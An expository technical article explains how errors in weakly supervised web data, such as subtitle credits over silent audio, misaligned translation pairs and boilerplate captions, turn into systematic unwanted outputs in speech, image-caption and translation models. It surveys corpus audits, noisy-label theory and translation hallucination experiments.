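# How noise in weakly supervised training data becomes systematic unwanted model behavior

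## Weakly supervised data and the errors it contains

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper outputs an Arabic line meaning "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" when it is given complete silence as Arabic audio. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects similar outputs that users have reported in other languages. The German output is a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and the Romanian one is a reminder to like and subscribe.

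Weak supervision means training on labels that come with the data and that nobody has verified for the purpose. Speech recognizers train this way on large amounts of subtitled audio from the web, image models on pictures and the text beside them on web pages, and translation systems on websites that exist in two languages. These labels contain errors. For example, subtitlers often add lines that nobody speaks at the end of a video, over music or silence. Many label errors average out over millions of examples, but others produce behavior that recurs whenever the relevant input appears. Which happens depends a good deal on how the errors are distributed, not only on how many there are.

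### Why developers accept unchecked labels

Human-validated transcripts are scarce. SpeechStew merged seven existing speech datasets and reached 5,140 hours. Projects that did without human validation had reached 10,000 and 30,000 hours before *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) introduced Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours. Of those, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English.

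The other attraction of weakly supervised data is its variety. A recognizer trained on one clean dataset becomes good at that dataset, including its quirks. Radford and colleagues found that recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading books aloud, could match or beat a human listener on LibriSpeech but still make about twice as many errors as the human on other recordings. Whisper largely closed that gap without training on LibriSpeech. In *OLMoASR*, a later open project, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) similarly found that training the same kind of model on web data gave better results on many of the test sets than training it on academic datasets.

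So the trade is often a good one. But Radford and colleagues cautioned that although diverse audio makes a model more robust, diversity in transcript quality doesn't have the same benefit. They therefore filtered their data, though lightly by the standards of later projects.

### How web pairs come about

Each training example pairs an input with a target, such as an audio segment with its transcript. For speech, collectors look for recordings that already have subtitles. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) built keyword lists from each language's Wikipedia, searched YouTube for videos under a Creative Commons licence, and downloaded the audio with its subtitles. It used the uploader's subtitles where they existed and YouTube's automatic ones otherwise. The dataset contains 1.1 million hours in 147 languages. Only 3.7% of it has uploaders' subtitles, compared with 20% in the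 previous version, so most of the labels are the output of another speech recognizer.

The next step is to split long recordings into short training examples. For Whisper, Radford and colleagues cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. This pairing depends entirely on the timestamps. If a credit line appears on screen during the last seconds of a film, it becomes the training target for half a minute of closing music.

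Image captions mostly come from alt text, the short description a page's author adds to a picture for readers who cannot see it. LAION-5B is the largest of the open LAION collections of image addresses and captions. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), its makers took addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and chose which pairs to keep using scores from CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP had itself learned from about 400 million pairs of web images and captions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected these by searching for text that matched about 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

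Translation pairs need two matching steps, and either can fail. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes how CCAligned, a large corpus of translation pairs, was built. Software treats two web pages as translations of each other if their addresses differ only in the language code. It then splits both pages at the line breaks and matches lines whose embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, are close together. WikiMatrix, another corpus, starts from looser matches because it pairs sentences by embedding across language editions of Wikipedia, where articles on the same topic need not be translations of each other.

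### Misaligned pairs, boilerplate and toxic text

In a misaligned pair, the target does not describe, transcribe or translate the input. Kreutzer and colleagues give the example of the English phrase "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" paired with a Kongo sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France. Both texts are well formed and about Paris, and their embeddings would be close together.

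Their audit is the standard historical reference for how common this is. Fifty-one volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language or language-pair corpora, drawn from five public collections. For the three collections of translated text, with every language counted equally, they found:

| Collection | Correct | Misaligned | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
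| CCAligned | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% |

The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, which lowers the averages. When each language is weighted by its share of the data, the correct portion rises to 54% for CCAligned, 83% for ParaCrawl and 51% for WikiMatrix. Data for large languages can also contain many errors. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a hand check of 200 German–English pairs from an earlier version of ParaCrawl, in which 41% were misaligned and another 23% contained the wrong language.

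Five years after *Quality at a Glance*, data for small languages has not obviously improved. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same method to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The NLLB corpus lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, and 99 of the 100 they sampled were unusable. Elsewhere in their material, the Lombard word "perodegh" is paired with the target "Dorothy Garrod", the name of an archaeologist. The study covers one language and samples 100 lines per corpus, so its figures should not be assumed to hold for French. But it does show that a corpus's nominal size can be a poor guide to how much of it is usable, since a Lombard–Italian set of 346 pairs was 88% usable.

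The best measurement for speech comes from Japanese data. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, collected 90,000 hours of speech in 72 million samples, trained a recognizer on all of it, and compared the recognizer's transcripts with the original labels. They scored each sample by the number of wrong, missing and added characters as a share of the label's length. A quarter of the samples scored 2.9% or less, which is close to perfect agreement. More than 3 million, about 4%, scored 100% or more, and Matsuura and Mimura conclude that those labels do not reflect the speech at all. Some of those labels may still be correct, because a recognizer also fails on difficult audio. Many samples between the extremes have smaller faults, such as a label that begins "but where the knee bends" for a clip that starts partway through "where".

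Other projects report more striking figures, but these are less informative because they measure how much data was filtered out rather than how much was wrong. Ngo and colleagues found transcripts that were unrelated to the audio, incomplete or out of time with it, and a filter against these removed 55% of about 2 million hours. *OWSM v4* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2025) cut the original YODAS speech corpus from 370,000 hours to 166,000. Its last filtering step discarded an entire 30-second example if any one of its utterances fell in the worst-aligned tenth for its language. That rule alone removed 118,000 hours, a good part of which was presumably fine.

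The share of bad pairs on the web can also change over time. Chen and colleagues trained recognizers on YODAS v3 in seven languages, and in six of them the best model used no filtering by alignment score. They suspect that YouTube's automatic subtitles have improved. Automatic subtitles don't contain subtitler credits, but they do carry over the errors of the recognizer that produced them.

Comparable figures for mismatched images and captions are harder to find. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset that kept about 90 million real images out of 2.9 billion raw pairs, but this 3% again measures how strict the selection was, not how many pairs were mismatched.

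Boilerplate is a different problem because the text may be correct, and the trouble is its repetition. The term covers identical or nearly identical text that recurs across many documents, such as subtitle credits, licence notices, and lines like "Reference number: 13634" from an online shop. In the Lombard part of CulturaX, a large web text corpus, Signoroni and Rychlý classed 93% of their sample as boilerplate, nearly all of it Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations that bots had filled in from templates. The share would have been higher if they had not counted the first copy of each template as correct. Such text is also hard to remove. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports that separating a page's main content from its menus and advertisements remains difficult after several rounds of refinement.

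Replacing web captions with machine-written ones does not remove the problem. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined up to a million captions from each of several such datasets. Every caption in PixelProse opened with a stock frame such as "The image shows", as did 99.98% of the released captions in PD12M. The share was below 1% in Recap-DataComp, so the frame is avoidable, but the hundred most common five-word openings still accounted for 28% of that dataset's captions.

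Toxic text means abuse, hate and pornographic material. Kreutzer and colleagues asked volunteers to flag it, and pornographic content made up 5.3% of CCAligned with languages counted equally, or 2.9% weighted by size. In the other four collections it stayed below 2% by either count, and text flagged as offensive never exceeded 0.2%. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarizes earlier analyses that found significant hateful content in the captions of two LAION collections. The images can be worse than the text. After researchers discovered links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, its publisher removed 2,236 links and issued a revised version. An abusive caption can also describe an abusive picture accurately, so a test of whether text and image agree will not filter out such pairs.

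These categories overlap. A credit line paired with silent audio is both boilerplate and a misaligned pair, which is part of why it causes so much trouble.

### What training and decoding do with the errors

A speech recognizer or translation model assigns probabilities to possible outputs. For each pair in the dataset, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the target more probable given the input, one piece of text at a time. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a right target from a wrong one. If silent audio is paired with a credit line, training makes credit lines more probable over silence, just as a good transcript makes the spoken words more probable. CLIP is trained differently, by raising the probability of picking an image's own caption out of a batch of captions, but this training also includes no check that the caption fits the image.

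When the trained model is in use, decoding turns its probabilities into one output. The simplest version picks the most probable next piece of text at each step and stops when the most probable piece is an end-of-text marker. Decoding hides less probable outputs, so an output with a probability of 10% may never appear, while one with 45% may appear every time.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 silent segments. The target is correctly empty for 400 of them and wrongly contains text for the other 600. If those 600 texts are all different, a model that fits the data well gives each of them a probability of 0.1% and the empty output 40%. Decoding that selects the most probable output then correctly returns nothing. If 450 of the 600 texts are instead the same credit line, that line gets 45% and is returned, even though the share of bad pairs is still 60%. Real models are more complicated, since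 they generate text piece by piece and apply what they learn from one input to similar ones, but the example shows the basic reason why the pattern of errors matters.

Random noise consists of errors unrelated to the input, such as a caption matched to the wrong picture because a list was scrambled. Errors that recur with a particular kind of input are structured noise, and the standard example is credit lines over silence. Structured noise may produce systematic behavior, meaning that the same output recurs across inputs, runs or models. Two Whisper models behaved this way on audio without speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that 54% of one model's outputs and 72% of the other's exactly matched entries in a list of known stray phrases. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) uses the word more loosely,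 calling such outputs systematic partly because they become more frequent in recordings with long pauses, even though the words may differ each time.

### How to tell that the data is the cause

An odd output's resemblance to web text suggests that web text caused it. Three kinds of evidence can support that conclusion, and they differ a lot in strength.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a known quantity of one type of error to a dataset, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained without the added errors. If nothing else changed, the added errors explain the difference. The weakness of this method is that artificial errors may be cleaner or more uniform than those on the web. Researchers can also remove suspect pairs and make the same comparison. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one small recognizer on YODAS data without their alignment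 filter, its word error rate passed 100% in nine of eleven languages on one benchmark, often because the model kept repeating a few pieces of text. (The rate can exceed 100% because it divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words actually spoken.) With the filter, the rate did not exceed 55% in any language.

Early versions of Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names. Radford and colleagues, who developed the model and saw its training data, explain that many transcripts named the person speaking, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who that is. They then trained the model briefly on transcripts without such names and the behavior disappeared, which is stronger evidence than their statement alone. But OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot count the names.

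The weakest grade of evidence is inference from outputs alone, and the credits that Whisper produces during silence belong here. The inference that they came from subtitles is still quite good, since it is hard to see where else a model would get a dated credit for a German broadcaster. It is much less certain why silence triggers them. The users Healy quotes think the model learned a direct link between silence and credits, because credits so often run over a silent ending. Zolkepli mainly attributes the behavior to the part of Whisper that generates text, which falls back on fluent text of a kind that was common in training when the audio offers little evidence. These explanations could both be true, but if the direct link is the full explanation, deleting credits that sit over silence from the training data should fix the problem, whereas if Zolkepli is right, a model trained without those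 pairs might well output some other stock phrase.

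## When a model ignores label errors and when it learns them

Research on noisy labels is about what a model learns when some of its training labels are wrong. Most of it covers classification, where the target is one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", rather than a transcript or caption. The main result is that, given enough data, a model outputs whichever label is most common for inputs of a given kind, whether or not that label is right. The 1,000 silent segments described earlier are a simple example. With some care, the result can also be applied to longer outputs.

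### Random errors and the 50% limit

The mathematical treatment of label errors goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which considered yes-or-no labels. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by sight. During training the official searches every traveler's luggage, but some searches miss contraband, and others find goods that somebody hid in an innocent person's bag. Every traveler's label has the same probability τ of being wrong.

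Suppose the official considers a rule that is truly wrong about a share d of travelers. The rule can disagree with a training label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − τ), or the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)τ. Adding these gives:

disagreement = τ + d(1 − 2τ)

With 20% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of travelers disagrees with 26%. The noise makes both rules look worse than they are, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels. This holds for any noise rate below 50%, so the official can pick the rule that fits the noisy labels best. At 50%, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the labels contain no information.

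The cost of noise is that learning takes more data. The gap between a perfect rule and one with error ε shrinks from ε to ε(1 − 2τ), and small gaps are hard to see in small samples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number of examples:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2τ)²)

Here N is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. By this formula, 40% noise multiplies the required data by 25 and 45% noise by 100. With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, a model needs about 2,100 examples without noise, 53,000 at 40% noise and 212,000 at 45%. People who collect web data can often gather that many more examples, which is part of why weak supervision works.

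### One rule for three kinds of noise

Most tasks have more than two labels, and errors tend to favor some labels over others. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other labels. Under class-dependent noise, the chances depend on the true label, so a dog is mislabeled "cat" more often than "fish". Under input-dependent noise, the chances also depend on the individual example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a sharp one.

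A single formula covers all three. Let P(j|x) be the probability that the true label of input x is j. For a clear picture of a dog this is close to 1 for "dog", but for an ambiguous picture several labels have a real chance. Let T_jk(x) be the chance that an example with input x and true label j carries the label k in the dataset. An example can arrive at label k from any true label, so the total probability of seeing k is a sum over the possibilities:

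P(recorded label k|x) = Σ_j T_jk(x) P(j|x)

Ordinary training makes the model reproduce these recorded frequencies. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a label accounts for 30% of the targets on a set of indistinguishable inputs, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of exactly 30%. A higher probability adds more loss on the examples with other labels than it removes on the examples with this one, and a lower probability also increases the total. A well-fitted model therefore outputs the label k with the largest sum. "Well-fitted" means that the model has trained on enough data to estimate the frequencies but has not begun to memorize individual examples.

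For symmetric noise with K labels, the true label survives with probability 1 − τ and each wrong one appears with probability τ/(K − 1). The sum then simplifies to:

τ/(K − 1) + (1 − τK/(K − 1)) P(k|x)

The first term is the same for every label. The factor in front of P(k|x) is positive when τ is below (K − 1)/K, so the label with the highest true probability also has the highest recorded one. For two labels this is Angluin and Laird's limit of 50%, and for ten labels it is 90%. At 80% noise, an unmistakable picture of a cat has the label "cat" in 20% of cases, while each of the nine wrong labels gets only 8.9%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Label Noise* on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed high as they randomized more of the labels, then fell sharply at around 90%. If the labels are whole transcripts, the number of possible wrong ones is enormous,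 so the limit is close to 100%.

Class-dependent noise is more likely to change an input's most likely label, especially when the input is ambiguous. Suppose 20% of dogs are labeled "cat" and all cats are labeled correctly. A picture that clearly shows a dog still has an 80% chance of being labeled "dog". But a picture with a 55% chance of showing a dog and a 45% chance of showing a cat has a 44% chance of being labeled "dog" and a 56% chance of being labeled "cat", so its most likely label changes. Zhu and colleagues proved that the most likely label is guaranteed to stay the same for every input, however ambiguous, only if the wrong labels at each input are spread evenly.

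Labels can also remain informative while an ordinary model gets the answer wrong. With two classes, the usual condition for informative labels is that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and Diochnos points out that one of them may then exceed one half. For example, if 60% of silent clips and 90% of speech clips are labeled "speech", the error rates are 60% and 10%. Someone who knew both rates could recover the truth from enough data, but a model trained in the ordinary way would answer "speech" every time.

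Input-dependent noise can leave the labels good nearly everywhere but make a wrong label the most common one in one region. The model is then wrong throughout that region and right elsewhere, and the overall noise rate is a poor guide to the region's size. Zhu and colleagues give an encouraging example from the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by people, in which 40% of the labels are wrong. They compared a simple classifier trained on the clean labels with one trained on the noisy labels, and estimated that the flipped region contains at most 4% of the pictures. A simple classifier trained on the noisy labels, using picture features from a model trained without labels, was right 95.7% of the time.

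The same work also shows that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error smaller than (K − 1)/K times the share of inputs in the flipped region, even with more data of the same kind. Ignoring the noise comes close to this limit, so other methods can improve little on its worst-case error unless they use outside knowledge.

A few errors can be enough to make a model learn the wrong label for a rare kind of input. Diochnos retells a proof by Kearns and Li in which an adversary picks an input that makes up a share ε of the data, then replaces training examples with wrongly labeled copies of it until both labels are equally common for that input. No algorithm can then tell which label is right. The adversary has to replace only ε/(1 + ε) of the training set. For an input that makes up 2% of the data, that is slightly less than 2%, whereas random errors would have to affect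 nearly 50%. Errors by subtitlers can also concentrate on a rare input, even though subtitlers aren't trying to mislead the model.

### An invented example with silent audio

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 audio segments, 20,000 contain no speech. Of these, 15,000 correctly have an empty transcript. The other 5,000 have text, which in 2,000 cases is the same subtitle credit. A model trained on this corpus should output nothing when there is no speech, since 75% of the segments without speech have an empty target and only 10% have the credit.

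Now suppose the developer keeps only one in ten of the segments with empty transcripts, reasoning that a recognizer learns very little from thousands of blank targets. This seems reasonable and adds no errors to the data.

| Target on silent segments | Before | Share | After | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 15,000 | 75% | 1,500 | 23% |
| The credit line | 2,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 31% |
| 3,000 different texts | 3,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 46% |

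The credit line is still only 0.2% of the corpus, but it is now the most common target on silence. The 3,000 other texts make up nearly half of the silent targets, but each appears only once. The outcome is also sensitive to the fraction of blank segments the developer keeps, a setting few people would think about. Keeping one in seven would leave about 2,140 blank segments, and the empty output would then be the most common target.

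The problem would barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 10,000 segments, again with 2% silent, and the others contain 60 words each. A model that transcribes all speech perfectly but adds a four-word credit to every silent segment would add 800 wrong words to 588,000 spoken ones. Its word error rate would be 0.14%, or zero on a test set without silent segments.

The example simplifies in two ways. Real silence varies, so a credit might be the most likely output for closing music but not for the hum of an empty room. A recognizer also generates text piece by piece, so a word that opened many of the 3,000 other texts could be the most likely at the first step, and the decoding method affects what follows.

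### Training on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much noise neural networks tolerate in practice. For each correctly labeled picture, they added pictures with random labels, up to 100 on MNIST. At that level, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because some random labels are right by chance. Fully random labels would have given 10.1. A network trained on this data still recognized 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

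Results on harder images were similar, though at lower ratios. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with many more classes, the ratio was 5 to 1, and the network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time. The type of model also mattered. A single-layer network's accuracy on MNIST fell to 40% at the highest ratio.

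Rolnick and colleagues explain this by how training averages adjustments across a batch of examples. Each example shifts the network's internal numbers toward predicting its own label. The shifts from random labels go in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels go the same way. Larger batches made the networks more robust, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall at all as the noise increased.

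These ratios can mislead because the experiments added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones. A developer who corrupts 99% of the labels in an existing dataset also loses most of the correct ones. That loss matters because the network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with 50.

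The experiment more relevant to web data used structured errors. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels in three patterns, favoring the digits most easily confused with the true one, the digits least easily confused with it, or digits in a random order. They varied the strength of each pattern from an even spread to the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Under all three patterns, accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the two labels were almost equally frequent, as the decision rule predicts. The experiment did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the correct one.

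The paper also did not test input-dependent noise. The wrong label could depend on which digit a picture showed, but not on how the digit was written, so bad handwriting was no more likely to be mislabeled than good. The paper's title is fair for the noise it tested, but we can infer little from it about credit lines over silence.

One of its lesser-known results is closer to that case. When the added examples were pure visual static with random labels, accuracy on real photographs did not drop at any noise level. But the test contained only real photographs, so it did not measure what the network had learned to output for static. Something similar may happen with silence in speech recognition. Bad labels on silent audio can leave the recognition of speech intact, and a developer who tests only on speech would not notice them.

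### Regular patterns come before arbitrary errors

Networks can also learn arbitrary errors if training goes on long enough. As Song and colleagues report, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that a deep network can fit an entire training set with any proportion of corrupted labels, after which it does badly on new examples. In the same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and memorize the exceptions later. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, treat this order as well documented. This order explains why accuracy on clean test data often peaks early in training and then declines.

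The averaging that Rolnick and colleagues describe may explain this. When an adjustment improves the output on thousands of examples, their gradients add up. The gradient from a single mislabeled picture has an effect mainly once the network fits the common patterns and the remaining errors dominate the loss.

Several remedies rely on this order. Developers can stop training early or discard the examples on which the loss stays high, since those are probably mislabeled. Neither is likely to work against repeated errors. Two thousand silent segments with the same credit line all train the model to link silence with that credit. This short rule fits every one of them and is statistically as regular as the link between barking and dogs.

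In the invented corpus, a well-fitted model gives the credit line a probability of 31% on silence, for a loss of 1.18. The correct empty target has a probability of 23% and a loss of 1.47, and each of the 3,000 one-off texts has a loss of about 8.8. A filter that discards the examples with the highest loss would remove the one-off texts first. If it discarded more than those, it would remove correct examples before the credits.

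Zhang and Arpit studied arbitrary labels, so applying their findings to repeated errors is an inference. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They damaged pictures with blur, static and other effects, had four trained classifiers label the results, and used one randomly chosen classifier's answer as the training label. The wrong labels were often concentrated in a single class. The classifiers tended to mislabel CIFAR-10 pictures as "frog" under heavy static and as "cat" under blur, and to mislabel damaged digits as 8s.

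Islam and colleagues then tested two well-known methods that select examples by their loss. In Co-Teaching, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. DivideMix separates the probably clean examples from the rest and treats the labels of the rest as missing. At noise rates of about 11% and 19%, both methods did roughly as well as on an older benchmark whose errors came from weak labelers looking at undamaged pictures. At 19%, for example, Co-Teaching scored 84.3% on data whose labels came from pictures with artificial snow, and 82.3% on the older benchmark. At high noise rates, however, both methods had failures that did not occur on the older benchmark at comparable rates.

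Labels from another model are especially suspect for this reason. Diochnos notes that they can be systematically biased in part of the input space, and wrong more than half the time there. The automatic subtitles that make up most of YODAS v3 are such labels. They may contain fewer errors overall than careless human subtitles, but a recognizer that mistranscribes a certain accent will probably do so in the same way thousands of times.

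### Limits of correcting for the noise

If the error probabilities T were known, training could correct for them. The standard method, forward correction, uses T to convert the model's probabilities for the true labels into probabilities for the recorded labels. Training then compares these with the labels in the dataset. With the correct T and unlimited data, this produces the same classifier as training on clean labels.

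The first difficulty is finding T. For a given input, the dataset shows only how often each recorded label occurs, which depends on both the unknown true labels and the unknown errors. These frequencies are always consistent with every label being right. For example, if 31% of silent segments are labeled with a credit line, the frequencies alone can't rule out that someone spoke the line quietly in those segments. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even when the errors depend only on the true class, their rates cannot be recovered without further assumptions.

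Input-dependent noise makes this much worse, because T can differ for every example. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2020) puts the number of unknowns at roughly the number of examples times K². For a million examples and ten classes, that is 100 million unknowns, with only one label per example to estimate them from. The paper's method avoids the full estimate and uses a few summary statistics of how the noise varies.

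Many methods instead assume one table of error rates for the whole dataset. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), for example, trains a model on examples that appear clean and uses its predictions to fill in a single class-by-class table. One could try this on silent audio by treating "empty transcript" as a class. But suppose film endings make up a tenth of all silences, and 60% of them are wrongly labeled with credits, while no other silences are. The table would then give an error rate of 6%, which is far too low for film endings, where the correction matters, and too high for pauses in a phone call.

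Knowing T exactly does not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the finer-grained CIFAR-100 using forward correction with the true error probabilities. Accuracy peaked early, and correction improved that peak, but with prolonged training accuracy fell back to the level of a network trained without correction.

Feng and colleagues attribute the collapse to memorization. A flexible network eventually treats each training example separately, and each example has only one recorded label. The corrected loss is then lowest when the network puts all its probability on the true label most likely to have produced that recorded label. Under symmetric noise, this is the recorded label itself, so the correction has no effect. The guarantee for forward correction assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover a network that has memorized a finite dataset. The collapse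 may matter less for models that pass over a very large corpus only a few times, but they did not test this.

### Mismatched images and captions

CLIP and similar models learn to match images with captions rather than choose from a fixed list of labels, so the decision rule does not apply to them directly. In *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) analyzed the effect of wrong captions in a simplified version of this training and found a similar result for random errors.

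In this model, a vector z of r numbers describes the content of an image. A matrix U turns this content into image features, and a second matrix Ũ turns the content of a caption into text features. Both sets of features also contain random variation unrelated to the content. In a correct pair, the image and caption share the same z. The clean fraction η is the share of correct pairs. In all other pairs, the caption's content is drawn independently of the image's, as if someone had shuffled the captions. Learning means recovering the directions in which U and Ũ express content.

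With linear encoders and a linear contrastive loss, the solution depends on the data only through the cross-covariance, a table of how strongly each image feature varies with each text feature across pairs. Correct pairs contribute UŨᵀ on average. Shuffled pairs contribute zero on average, because their image and text features are unrelated. The expected cross-covariance is therefore ηUŨᵀ, where η is the fraction of correct pairs, so mismatches weaken the signal but don't change its direction.

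A weaker signal is harder to find in a finite sample. Random fluctuations in the table shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, while the signal has strength η. The error, measured as the angle-based distance between the learned and true directions, is roughly the ratio of the two, 1/(η√n), ignoring factors for the number of features and the amount of random variation. Pareek and colleagues show that this rate is both an upper and a lower bound, so a better proof could not improve the dependence on η. The upper bound requires n to be at least of order 1/η².

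In teacher-based filtering, a first model, the teacher, trains on half of the unfiltered data and scores each pair in the other half by how well image and caption agree. A second model trains only on the pairs that score above a threshold. With an ideal teacher, correct pairs score r on average and shuffled pairs score 0.

A threshold of r/2 removes most of the shuffled pairs and gives an error of order 1/√(ηn). A threshold of 0 gives an error of order 1/√n, which no longer depends on η. This is better than using a perfect list of the correct pairs, which would only give 1/√(ηn), because a threshold of 0 also keeps about half of the shuffled pairs. The images and captions in those pairs happen to agree somewhat, and in this model that accidental agreement is useful evidence about U and Ũ.

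With the best threshold, the error is at most the smaller of these two bounds. The 1/√n bound has an extra factor of r, so it is smaller only when the clean fraction η is below about 1/r². This cutoff is about 6% with 4 content dimensions and 0.01% with 100, so the 1/√(ηn) bound is probably the relevant one for most web datasets.

Suppose a dataset has a million pairs and η = 0.3, so 300,000 of the pairs are correct. Without filtering, the error is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times what it would be if all the pairs were correct. Because error falls only with the square root of n, the dataset is equivalent to about 90,000 correct pairs. With filtering, the factor is 1/√0.3, or about 1.8, and the dataset is equivalent to about 300,000 correct pairs. These figures compare only rates of growth, and ignore the different constants in the two bounds and the half of the data that the teacher uses.

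Pareek and colleagues checked the rates on 10 million artificial pairs with r = 4, for ten values of η between 1 and 0.001. Without filtering, the error grew like 1/η until η became too small for the theory to apply. With filtering at a threshold of 0, the error grew like 1/√η at first and then leveled off, as predicted. They also point to results on real images and captions in which, as the clean fraction dropped, accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without it.

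The model's main weakness here is its assumption that mismatches are random. Pareek and colleagues defend this by arguing that much of the misalignment in web data comes from irrelevant captions picked up by automated collection. That is plausible for many pairs, but boilerplate captions often appear with a particular kind of picture, in which case the mismatches are not random.

By the same algebra, a stock caption that appears equally often on all kinds of images contributes nothing to the cross-covariance, because its presence is unrelated to the image's content. If it appears mainly on, say, product photographs with white backgrounds, it adds a term that links white backgrounds to the stock text. This term does not average out, and the model estimates it more precisely with more data. If the term is strong enough to be among the r directions that the teacher learns, the teacher will also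 give these pairs high scores, and the filter will keep them.

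## What machine translation experiments show about bad training pairs

Translation is the clearest test of how bad training pairs affect a model that generates text. Carefully translated corpora exist, so researchers can add known errors to clean data. The source sentence determines what the output should mean, so an invented translation is easy to recognize. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used models small enough to retrain for each variation, in some cases within days on a single GPU. Researchers have since repeated some of the tests on large language models.

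These experiments usually measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. A program counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a human translation, and deducts points if the output is too short. Even good translations score well below 100, because two translators rarely choose the same words. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, had ten people translate the same 500 English sentences and scored the versions against each other. They scored about 45 for French and 34 for German. A difference of half a point means little, but a model that loses ten points has usually begun to fail outright on many sentences.

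### Four patterns of bad pairs

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, started with 160,000 German–English pairs and added 21,000 bad ones, about 12% of the total. In every bad pair the target had nothing to do with the source. The four versions of the dataset differed only in what they repeated:

- 21,000 different sources, each with its own target
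- 21,000 different sources that shared 21 targets, so that each target occurred 1,000 times
- 21 sources that each occurred 1,000 times, with a new target every time
- 21 fixed pairs, each repeated 1,000 times

They trained one model on each version and one more without any bad pairs. Each model translated the ordinary test set and the 21 German sentences that served as the repeated sources. Two of the models had seen these sentences in training with bad targets, and the others had not seen them at all.

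| Added pairs | BLEU on the ordinary test | Outputs for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| All different | 33.75 | 7 unrelated to the source, none copied from training |
| Repeated targets | 33.26 | 8 copied a training target, 1 looped |
| Repeated sources | 34.03 | 16 looped |
| Fixed pairs | 33.89 | All 21 reproduced the bad target |

The paper reports that 38% of outputs copied a training target and 76% looped, but these percentages are based on only 21 sentences, so they represent 8 and 16 outputs. When Raunak and colleagues ran the same experiment from English to German, 2 of the 21 outputs copied a training target and 10 looped. The same types of failure occurred in both directions, but their frequency depends on the setting.

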